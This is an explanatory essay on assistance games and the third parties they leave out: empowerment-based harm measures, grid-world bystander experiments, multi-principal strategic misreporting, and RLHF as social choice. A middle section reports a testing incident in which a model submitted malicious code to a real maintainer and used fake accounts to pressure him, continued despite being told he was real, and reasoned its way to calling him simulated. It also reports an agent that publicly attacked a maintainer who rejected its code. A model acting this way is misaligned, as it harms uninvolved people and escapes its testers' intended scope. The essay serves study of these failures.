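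Folding the user's concern for her neighbor into θ also hides the reason for her choices. A staple is worth 0.7 − 0.4w to the considerate user. If we rescale her two values to add to 1, her apparent θ is 0.3/(1 − 0.4w), which is 0.5 when w is 1. A robot that watches her cannot tell whether she likes paperclips as much as staples or is sparing her neighbor. This doesn't matter while he sits at the next desk, but once he moves out, the robot will keep making the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, although she would now prefer 90 staples, worth 63.

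### Harm to someone whose wishes are unknown

The calculation above assumed that someone could quantify the neighbor's loss. A robot in a corridor or a software agent on the web meets people whose aims it cannot know, so researchers have looked for measures of harm that require little or no knowledge of those aims.

The early measures were mostly about objects. *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019) proposed penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase counts as a side effect because nobody can get back to a state with an intact vase. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposed penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Neither penalty refers to other people's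 interests, so someone's loss counts only if it also makes states harder to reach or changes what the agent itself could do.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari et al., 2022) adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well other people can expect to do in future, with a weight the designer can adjust. The agent does not have to know what the others want, but it needs a reasonable set of guesses about it.

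Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, do without the guesses. They measure harm by a loss of empowerment, which is the influence a person's actions have over what happens next. For a person i in state s, they define it as

Eᵢ(s) = I(Aᵢ ; S_H | S₀ = s)

where Aᵢ is the series of actions the person takes over the next H steps, S_H is the state at the end of them, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose that someone on a grid picks one of four moves at random and each takes her to a different cell. Her move then settles where she ends up, and her empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that either leaves her where she is, it falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is 0.

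Yang and colleagues then compare an assistant that has learned to help the user with a reference assistant in the same environment. For each assistant, they add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They count the learned assistant as disempowering the bystander if this sum is lower than it is with the reference assistant.

The measures disagree about simple cases, such as one where the neighbor's office has a door that only the assistant can open, and the assistant sometimes opens it.

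| Measure | What counts as a loss | Noise from staples | The door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States of the world become harder to reach | No | No, because he still gets out sometimes |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's own ability to pursue other goals changes | No | No, because the agent can do what it could before |
| Alamdari and colleagues' estimate | Others can expect to do worse | Yes, if the agent guesses that he wants quiet | Yes, if it guesses that he wants to leave |
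| Empowerment | A person's actions have less influence on what follows | No | Yes, because nothing he does decides whether he gets out |

The door illustrates Yang and colleagues' main argument for their measure, that a state can remain accessible to someone only because others bring it about. But empowerment captures none of the neighbor's 36 units of annoyance, because noise does not stop him from going anywhere. It also counts the loss of options he would never have used. Because empowerment measures control, a guarantee about it does not ensure his welfare.

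### The bystander experiments

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. It concerns moves that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would bring about. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if the learned assistant makes such moves more often than the reference does and the resulting losses outweigh the bystander's gains elsewhere. Suppose the learned assistant makes four more of these moves than the reference, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, while its other actions add at most 1.5 bits. The bystander then has a net loss of at least 0.5 bits.

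This is little more than arithmetic, since the theorem assumes a limit on the gains and then subtracts. The user's benefit is not part of the calculation, but it explains why training would lead an assistant to choose these moves. The theorem also gives a reason to focus on the assistant's behavior rather than the surroundings, because a narrow passage does not harm the bystander unless the assistant tends to block it.

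To see how often this happens, the researchers built a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell, earn one point on arrival and get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes can block their way. The layout generator starts the user where boxes can hem it in and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so at first the user needs help and the bystander generally does not.

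The assistant learned by trial and error, with one of two objectives. One version maximized the user's empowerment. The other inferred the user's goal and acted to help the user reach it. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. Yang and colleagues tested four levels of capability with 100 layouts for each, and counted the layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
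|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The choice of objective made a large difference for the two assistants without a physical position on the grid, but no statistically significant difference for the two with one. More capability did not always mean more harm. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment did less damage when it could move any box than when it had to stand beside a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

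They also watched what the assistants did in the layouts where the bystander lost most. When an assistant could only push boxes, it sometimes shoved them toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then sat on the goal for the rest of the episode. When it could also pull them, it arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. When the assistant could move any box, a bystander that started out stuck in a corner stayed there, because freeing it never benefited the user.

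### Why inferring the goal did worst

The 96 percent figure came from the assistant that paid closest attention to what its user wanted. When the user was nearby and the bystander tried to move, this assistant repeatedly froze the bystander. In Yang and colleagues' explanation, an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that may interfere with that goal, and freezing the bystander is an effective way to remove the noise.

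The assistant that maximized empowerment could also stop the bystander from moving, but it had less reason to. It estimates how much control the user has by simulating possible futures in which the bystander moves at random. Its estimate already includes the bystander's movements, so it has less to gain from stopping them. This hypothesis fits the recorded behavior, but the researchers did not test it, for example by training a goal-inferring assistant that also expects random movement.

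In both cases the bystander is only part of the dynamics. The office robot makes a milder version of the same mistake, because the more exactly it knows θ, the more reliably it chooses the 90 staples. According to an appendix to the paper, an assistant trained to get the user to a goal can observe that goal, so the harm probably doesn't come from ignorance of what the user wants. Such an assistant is not penalized for freezing the bystander, and doing so occasionally clears the user's path.

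### Worse off than what?

All eight rates depend on the reference assistant, and Yang and colleagues chose one that acts at random. They call it a reference for "no assistance", but an assistant that shifts boxes at random will sometimes release a bystander who is stuck in a corner. A learned assistant that leaves the box where it is therefore counts as disempowering, even though the bystander would be just as stuck with no assistant at all. Yang and colleagues call this a harm of omission, but it is a harm only if the assistant owed the bystander help. The earlier side-effect penalties did not raise this question because they compared the agent's action with doing nothing.

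The reference causes a different problem in the last row of the table, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander. If freezing were one of 20 equally likely actions, the bystander would be frozen about 14 percent of the time. A learned assistant that never froze anybody would look safer by comparison. The fall from 31 to 27 percent is therefore poor evidence that an empowerment-maximizing assistant becomes safer when it can freeze people, and it is also smaller than the standard error of either figure. The 96 percent is more convincing because the goal-inferring assistant left the bystander with less control than even a reference that freezes people at random.

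The size of the losses also matters. Yang and colleagues' definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small. If the experiments used this definition unchanged, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would reduce the bystander's empowerment in about half the layouts by chance. Rates between 43 and 61 percent would then be weak evidence of a general tendency to harm, though they would still show that harm is common.

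Some of the error is probably in the other direction. The definition of empowerment accounts for the learned assistant's behavior, but the program that estimates it simulates everyone moving at random for the three steps it looks ahead. An assistant that has stopped on the bystander's goal moves away in this simulation, so the estimate understates how firmly it blocks the bystander.

To show that an assistant leaves bystanders no worse off than before it arrived, researchers need to compare their outcomes with those in a world where the assistant does nothing. They need a more demanding baseline to show that it treats bystanders as well as it reasonably could. The random policy is not exactly the right baseline for either claim. The experiments do show that two assistants with the same user, the same powers and the same kinds of layout can differ greatly in what they do to a third person.

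### Putting the bystander into the objective

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this with an objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. They used 110 new layouts in which a key had to be picked up before anyone could enter a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

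Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward under the joint objective, and the bystander earned significantly more. In one layout that the researchers examined closely, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the user there gave up only part of the benefit of having an assistant. Yang and colleagues remark that such an assistant may in some sense be better aligned with broader social values, but they leave open whether the trade is worthwhile.

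Equal weights produce the same trade in the office, where the user's payoff falls from 63 to 50 and the neighbor's loss shrinks from 36 to 20. Any weight on the neighbor's payoff below 13/16 leaves his loss at 36, because the robot has only three options and its choice changes only when the weight passes a threshold.

Equal weights become harder to defend as the number of bystanders grows. With two neighbors who each lose 0.4 per staple, the total is highest if the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 27 to the user. She might reasonably doubt that the robot was worth buying. If a designer gives every affected person the same weight as the user, the robot in effect serves bystanders too, but giving them no weight brings back the original problem. Yang and colleagues say that the data don't determine whom to prioritize. They add that the joint objective requires the assistant to know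 what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

Instead of giving harm to neighbors a weight, the designer could set a limit on it. The office robot could be told to do the best it can for the user without harming any neighbor by more than 20, and it would make the mixed batch whether there was one neighbor or ten. A limit is easier to explain than a weight and stays the same however many neighbors there are. But someone still has to choose the number, and the robot would ignore any harm below it.

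### Passers-by who help robots

The bystander on the grid follows a fixed plan and never reacts to the assistant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt when a machine keeps getting in their way. People also help machines that are not theirs. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier observations of pedestrians who cleared obstacles for stuck robots, pushed delivery robots through heavy snow, or paused their own work to let a robot pass.

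Yu and colleagues studied how a robot might ask for such help without imposing on anyone. They built a machine that looked like a sidewalk delivery robot, which an operator steered remotely, and staged situations in which it got stuck in front of something ambiguous, such as a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw what the robot was unsure about and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

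The researchers ran the study at three places over a total of nine days. In the first days, most passers-by walked on without paying the robot much attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed, and when that did not significantly increase engagement, they tried a two-note beep.

A passer-by who stops plays a different role in the model from the neighbor in the office. She decides whether to help, and the robot learns from what she says about the puddle, but no one's reward accounts for her time. Yu and colleagues call such people "non-obligated" participants and note other researchers' concern that companies may come to depend on this invisible labor.

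Leaving that time out can change the robot's behavior. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a three-minute detour and a direct route on which it gets stuck one time in four. If it has to wait 20 minutes for a technician, the average delay on the direct route is five minutes, so the detour is better. If a passer-by frees it within two minutes, the average delay is only half a minute. The robot will then take the direct route and get stuck more often, and passers-by will spend an average of half a minute per trip helping it. The total time lost is still lower, at one minute instead of three, but the company and its customer get all of the saving, while people who never agreed to help do part of the work.

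The study also gives a reason not to model helpful strangers as a fixed part of the street. Most people walked past the robot, so a planner that assumed quick help would often have misjudged how long the robot would stand there.

### The maintainer in the UK security test

Software agents can affect many more third parties than a robot on a sidewalk can, and the usual tests may not record those effects. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of shopping agents by Wang, Li and colleagues, notes that some existing benchmarks judge an agent by its own user's task, so the results don't show when the agent unfairly passes over a seller's product.

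A serious case came to light in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance by the maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

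A tester set a task, a machine pursued it, and a third person whom the task did not mention was harmed. This looks like the framing trap, but "the model left someone out" could refer to the design of the test, the information the machine had, or the objective it pursued, and the evidence differs for each.

The test's design did leave out the maintainer. It was built around a simulated network, but the agent could reach the open internet, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models had no instruction to stay off it. Without internet access, the model could not have harmed the maintainer, whatever it was disposed to do. The institute's cyber tests no longer include that access by default. But the access doesn't explain why the model attacked the maintainer.

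Ignorance was a plausible explanation at first. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent had acted only out of ignorance, telling it the truth should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated replays with no internet connection. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically condenses earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked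 it directly about the situation.

After about four of the added facts, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every replay. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in circumstances where, if asked, they said that a real person would be harmed.

The office calculation helps explain how this can happen. If the model assigns probability p to the target being real, and gives weight w to the harm h that an attack would then cause, the weighted expected harm of attacking is w × p × h. The researchers raised p. When w is zero, or too small for the harm to outweigh the value of completing the task, raising p does not change the decision, just as the office robot would keep making staples after someone told it about the neighbor. This is only an analogy, since a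 language model does not do this calculation explicitly. But it suggests why a designer who responds to such a case by supplying more information about third parties may be fixing the wrong thing.

A direct prohibition had a larger effect. When the researchers kept the 16 facts in the summary and added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still alarming, although people would normally put such an order in their instructions rather than in a summary of past work. The experiment does not show how well the prohibition would have worked without the facts.

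Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model, when asked whether the maintainer was real, often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. The formula leaves this out. For instance, the model took signs that he used AI coding tools as evidence that the testers had planted the account, although plenty of real programmers use such tools. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they did not have the details of the training.

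If they are right, the case fits poorly with the assistance game's assumption that the machine's beliefs follow from the evidence and its objective affects only its choice of action. Even if a modeler added the maintainer to such a game and gave his payoff a large weight, the guarantee would still fail for a machine whose objective biased its reasoning until it no longer believed he existed.

Models from more than one company showed the same behavior in a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six models in 0 to 8 percent. When models held back, some mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles. Such obstacles protect a third party only until a more capable model gets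 around them. Anthropic's later models attacked far less, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A case from outside testing is even harder to explain by a missing party. In a post on its research from summer 2026, Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that offered code to the widely used plotting library matplotlib. After a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent had clearly taken account of the maintainer and his power to decide, but it lacked sufficient regard for his interests or his right to say no.

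## Adding more people to be served

Many machines serve several people at once. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models this by extending the assistance game from one principal to N. Each human has a private reward function that the robot does not know at first. The designer picks a social welfare function, which combines the N rewards into one number, and the robot maximizes that number. The paper mostly uses the sum of the rewards, but it also mentions using the lowest individual reward.

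When more people are added, the robot and the humans no longer share a payoff. The robot maximizes the humans' total reward while each human maximizes her own, so a person may do better by misleading the robot about what she wants.

### Two users who disagree

Suppose Sara and Peter share the robot that makes paperclips and staples. Sara has θ = 0.3 and prefers staples. Peter has θ = 0.8 and prefers paperclips. For simplicity, assume that each of them reports a value of θ to the robot.

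| The robot makes | Sara | Peter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 27 | 72 | 99 |
| 50 paperclips and 50 staples | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 63 | 18 | 81 |

If both tell the truth, the robot makes the mixed batch. If Peter reports 1 instead, the robot calculates that 90 paperclips are worth 27 + 90 = 117 in total, and makes them. Peter gains 22 and Sara loses 23. A much smaller lie, such as 0.82, would also work, because the robot makes only paperclips whenever the two reports add up to more than 10/9.

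Sara can answer a report of 1 by reporting 0. The reports then add up to 1, and the robot returns to the mixed batch. Neither person can now gain by changing their report, and the outcome is the same as if both had been honest.

But the reports no longer carry much information. If the true values were 0.1 for Sara and 0.6 for Peter, they would still report 0 and 1, and the robot would still make the mixed batch, worth 100 in total. Ninety staples would be worth 117, because Sara would care far more about staples than Peter would about paperclips.

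### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this kind of problem is very hard to avoid. His theorem covers any procedure that turns several people's choices into one outcome without using chance, and it assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes. A procedure is straightforward, or strategyproof, if everyone has a choice that is best for them whatever the others do. A procedure with at least three possible outcomes cannot be straightforward unless it has a dictator, someone who can secure any outcome regardless of the others. In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem to procedures that involve chance. The only straightforward ones are lotteries over rules that each either have just two possible outcomes or let one person choose from a menu.

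Sara and Peter each have a report that is always best, although it is dishonest. A lower report can only move the robot toward staples, so Sara should always report 0 and Peter should always report 1. Their colleague Mina, who has θ = 0.5 and likes the mixed batch best, faces a dilemma. To get that batch, she must report 1/9 or less if the person she shares the robot with reports 1, but at least 8/9 if that person reports 0.

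The office game meets two of Gibbard's conditions, since it has three outcomes and no dictator. It does not meet the condition that people may have any preferences, because no value of θ makes the mixed batch the worst option. That would require both θ and 1 − θ to exceed 5/9. The options therefore lie on a line from paperclips to staples, with the mixed batch in the middle, and a median rule is straightforward. Each user votes for an option, the robot adds a fixed vote for the mixed batch, and it makes the middle option among the three votes. Sara votes for staples, Peter votes for paperclips, and neither can gain by voting differently. However, the rule does not account for how strongly they feel. With true values of 0.1 and 0.6, it would again choose the mixed batch, which is worth 17 less to them in total than staples.

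In a second paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) argue that designers cannot usually count on such an order, because rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. Designers also cannot count on manipulation being too hard to work out. One common method of learning from demonstrations adjusts the robot until features of its behavior, such as the time it spends in each area, match the average of what people showed it. The researchers found a fast algorithm for exploiting this method. If Peter wants the robot to spend 8 minutes of every 10 in one area and Sara demonstrates 2, honestly demonstrating 8 gets him only 5. He would have to demonstrate 14 to get 8, but the most he can demonstrate is 10, which gets him 6.

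### A bandit game in which lying costs something

Both 2020 papers look for a way around Gibbard's theorem by making it costly to mislead the robot. The first paper uses a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among a fixed set of options, called arms. The game works as follows:

1. Each arm has a fixed reward for each person, who knows her own rewards. Everyone's rewards add up to 1 across the arms.
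2. The robot lets each person pull an arm T times. It sees which arm she pulls but not what the arm is worth to her.
3. The robot takes the arm each person pulled most often as her favorite. It then pulls the arm that is the favorite of the most people, once.

If Peter's favorite arm is worth 0.6 to him and the next best is worth 0.4, he loses at least 0.2 with every misleading pull. To hide his favorite, he has to mislead the robot about half the time, giving up at least 0.1T over T pulls. The robot's one pull cannot be worth more than 0.6 to him, so he gains nothing by misleading it if he has more than six pulls. Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that if no arm is worth more than C to anyone, and everyone's favorite beats their next best by more than ε, honesty is the best strategy once T exceeds 2C/ε. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because people now care about their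 own pulls as well as the robot's final choice.

The bound compares what a person loses by lying only with the value of the robot's final pull. Colleagues who trade favors by reacting to each other's pulls could have other reasons to pull an arm they like less.

Knowing everyone's favorite arm is also not enough to maximize the total value. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues' later paper, three arms are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever pulls it, and either favorite yields only 0.6. This problem does not arise with one perfectly rational human.

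The researchers therefore designed a method that gets a complete ranking from each person. The robot lets a person collect the reward from each arm only once, so someone who prefers to be rewarded sooner will pick the arms in order from best to worst. An arm scores 1 point each time someone picks it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Half the time the robot chooses an arm uniformly at random, and otherwise it chooses one with probability proportional to its points. In the example, the outer arms score 4/3 each and the middle arm scores 1. The robot chooses the middle arm about 30 percent of the time, for an average total of 0.66. With M arms, the best total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the method's average, which is a weak guarantee when there are many options.

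### Collegial mechanisms

The later paper extends the idea from pulling arms to doing a job. People do part of the work themselves while the robot watches, and then the robot takes over. Fickinger and colleagues call the arrangement "collegial" if the humans earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. Person i chooses her demonstration τᵢ to maximize

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

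The first term is the value of her own work to her, multiplied by β, the weight she gives it. In the second term, g is the procedure that turns her demonstration and everyone else's (τ₋ᵢ) into the robot's behavior. If β is 0, she cares only about what the robot does, and Gibbard's theorem applies.

Fickinger and colleagues state that if all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every procedure is straightforward once β exceeds M. A person who gives a misleading demonstration gives up at least β in reward, and the robot's behavior can add at most M. If rewards need not be whole numbers, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest difference in reward between anyone's best action and a worse one.

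These bounds need two qualifications. M limits the reward for a single step, so a robot that acts for T steps could produce behavior worth up to MT, and β would have to be larger to match. The argument also fails when someone has several equally good demonstrations, because they can choose among them strategically without losing any reward. In the office, for example, Mina has θ = 0.5, so two paperclips, two staples and one of each are all worth exactly 1 to her. If her colleague makes paperclips, she can make staples so that the robot chooses the mixed batch, and no value of β will prevent this.

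People who are nearly indifferent are also hard to keep honest. Take someone with θ = 0.52 whose colleague makes two paperclips. If she also makes two paperclips, the robot will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes two staples, she loses 0.08 on her own work, but the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, a gain of 3.2. She will be honest only if β is at least 3.2/0.08 = 40.

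A large β discourages teaching as well as lying. The user with θ = 0.49 in the original assistance game gave up 0.02 to teach the robot and gained 4.1. With β above 205, she would not teach it and would work as if it were not there.

Smaller weights can still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random and each voter's utilities adding up to 1. A voter can gain by misleading when the other two split between the options she likes less. Voting for her favorite then creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average, so she should switch to her second choice if it is worth more than 1/3, which is the case for one third of all possible preferences. If she also receives the value of whatever she votes for (β = 1), the share of preferences for which she should switch falls to one ninth.

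### When people have something at stake

Fickinger and colleagues apply their idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive posts. This is plausible for pranks, but people also keep sincere opinions to themselves at work, so fear of those consequences can suppress honest information too.

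The conditions are most likely to hold when colleagues do a job for its own sake and a robot then takes over a small part of it. But most AI systems act many times on what they have learned. If the robot in the bandit game pulled its chosen arm 1,000 times instead of once, the same argument would require more than 6,000 pulls from Peter instead of more than six. People who rate a chatbot's answers for a living usually earn the same whichever answer they choose, so their β is close to 0.

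### What comparisons reveal

Language models learn from such ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, an algorithm fits a reward model that gives each response a score, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one score to people who disagree amounts to choosing a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the standard method ranks responses by the Borda rule, which scores each response by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

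Practical reward models cannot score every response separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that the standard training method, and a broad family of similar ones, can produce a model that ranks one response above another that everyone prefers. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. The paper also introduces a rule that never makes this error. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), offers a trainable method that makes fewer such errors than the standard one.

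Even a perfect fit would leave out information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this omission can matter. In their model, each response gives a person a utility between 0 and 1, and the larger the difference in utility between two responses, the more likely she is to choose the better one. A parameter, here called η, sets how sharply her choices respond to that difference. With η = 5, she picks the better response 99 percent of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 62 percent of the time if it is higher by 0.1.

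Suppose that one person in five gets a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from B, while the other four get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. A then wins about half of the comparisons (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.501). The data look as if everyone were indifferent between the two, yet A gives people an average utility of 0.2 and B only 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues' main theorem turns this into a general limit. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average utility, however many people take part. For η = 5 the exact figure is 39 percent. Nash learning from human feedback, which is designed to find a mix of responses that does at least as well as any other mix in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its shortfall can grow exponentially with η when developers keep the trained model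 close to the original, as they normally do. These are worst-case results and do not show how much utility ordinary training loses.

Asking each person more questions can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to recover the mix of preferences in a population. The method requires a record of which answers came from the same person. But Gölz and colleagues show that their limit still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when people make several comparisons.

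### Honest votes on small questions

These results assume that people choose according to their real preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped that assumption and showed that one strategic person can almost completely ruin the result of a method that estimates everyone's rewards and maximizes the total. They also used a theorem related to Gibbard's to prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best total. Their partial solution takes the median of people's estimated weights on each feature. It is approximately strategyproof if the system can adjust each feature independently.

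*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a model's behavior as a long series of choices between two responses, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A model's "impact" is a list of the average amounts of each feature that its choices deliver. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these amounts.

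Their main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of two possible impacts is also possible. Each impact inside the set can be produced by some setting of the model's parameters, and impacts on the edge can be approached as closely as desired. Maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's welfare therefore becomes a standard problem with known solution methods, and the designer can add further requirements, such as a minimum for each person.

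Because of the same structure, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences if people vote separately on each choice. Each vote has only two outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, and the assumptions ensure that nobody's preference on one choice depends on how the others turn out. This independence would fail for a user who mainly wants consistent answers to related questions.

One rule of this kind answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF has the same effect on welfare if the training queries match those the model receives in use. If raters also make no mistakes, they have no reason to lie. But the rule considers only which answer each person prefers, so a minority can lose a great deal on a question that hardly matters to the majority. In the worst case, total welfare is an arbitrarily small fraction of the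 best possible total.

Losses were smaller in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, some did worse than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under RLHF, under the random-person rule, and even when the model maximized the total. Setting a minimum for each person prevented it but lowered the average.

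### Units and weights

As with the user and her neighbor, the total counts one unit of reward equally for everyone. The office robot sets the units by making each user's values for a paperclip and a staple add up to 1. If Peter's units counted for 5 percent more than Sara's, 90 paperclips would have the highest total. If his counted for less than about 41 percent as much as hers, 90 staples would. Peter's behavior can't determine how much his units should count relative to Sara's, because multiplying all his rewards by the same positive number leaves his choices unchanged.

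The choice of scale can change what a robot does. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' preferences after scaling each person's list of weights so that their squares add up to 1. It notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. If Peter's θ were 0.82, the office robot would make 90 paperclips if each person's values were scaled to add up to 1, but the mixed batch if they were scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

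Economists have tried to find a less arbitrary unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable if some outside change, such as an extra unit of a good, raises everyone's utility by the same amount. This rules out many scales, but often several remain, and the best outcome can depend on which one is used. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among them requires further economic or moral considerations. They don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

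Even with a common unit, someone has to decide how much each person counts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) defines the problem as maximizing a weighted sum of users' utilities, with the weights set from outside. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 language models on tasks with explicit rules, such as giving priority to a more senior user's instructions. Even with these rules, the models followed instructions much less well when users' requests conflicted.

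Wojtowicz and colleagues show that guaranteeing a minimum to someone who would otherwise fall below it is equivalent to giving her more weight in the total. They leave open who should set such minimums and weights.

### Who counts as a principal

The list of principals can matter as much as the weights. If a third user with θ = 0.8 joins Sara and Peter, 90 paperclips are worth 171 in total and the mixed batch only 150. Peter gets what he wanted without lying, so he has a reason to bring in people who agree with him or, in an online service, to open a second account. Fickinger and colleagues note that Tay's pranksters used large numbers of messages as well as extreme ones, but their mechanisms mainly address the extreme ones. In RLHF, the developer chooses the principals by recruiting raters, since people outside the pool have no direct influence on the reward model.

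A third party can also become a principal. The neighbor who dislikes the noise of staples would then have a say, in addition to being counted in the total. Firms can be principals too, with interests of their own.

### What the wider model can still guarantee

Once someone has fixed the principals, units and weights, the game has a defined objective, although computing the best policy becomes harder as people join. A robot that knew everyone's rewards could maximize the total, but it could no longer guarantee each user the best result for her. For example, Sara gets 50 from the shared robot but would get 63 from her own.

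Honesty can be guaranteed under narrower conditions. A designer can use rules that ignore how strongly people feel, but this risks large losses for a minority. Rules that count strength of feeling can preserve more of the total benefit, but they need people whose own work gives them enough reason to be honest. Paid raters who train a chatbot mostly lack that reason, so a modeler who wants to count strength of preference has to assume honesty or find another way to check it.

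## Adding the organizations that build and deploy the system

An AI system usually reaches its user through two organizations. The provider builds it, and the operator deploys it in a product or a workplace. The two-agent model includes neither, and its only source of misalignment is the machine's ignorance of θ. But firms have interests, and whoever trains or configures the machine can write those interests into its reward.

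### A provider that earns from staples

Suppose the user of the office robot has θ = 0.6, and the robot has watched her long enough to know this. The provider also sells the wire for staples and earns 0.2 for each staple the robot makes. The provider has trained the robot to maximize the user's reward plus this revenue.

| The robot makes | User | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 54 | 0 | 54 |
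| 50 paperclips and 50 staples | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 90 staples | 36 | 18 | 54 |

This robot makes the mixed batch instead of the 90 paperclips it would make if it served only the user. That choice leaves the user 4 worse off and gives the provider 10.

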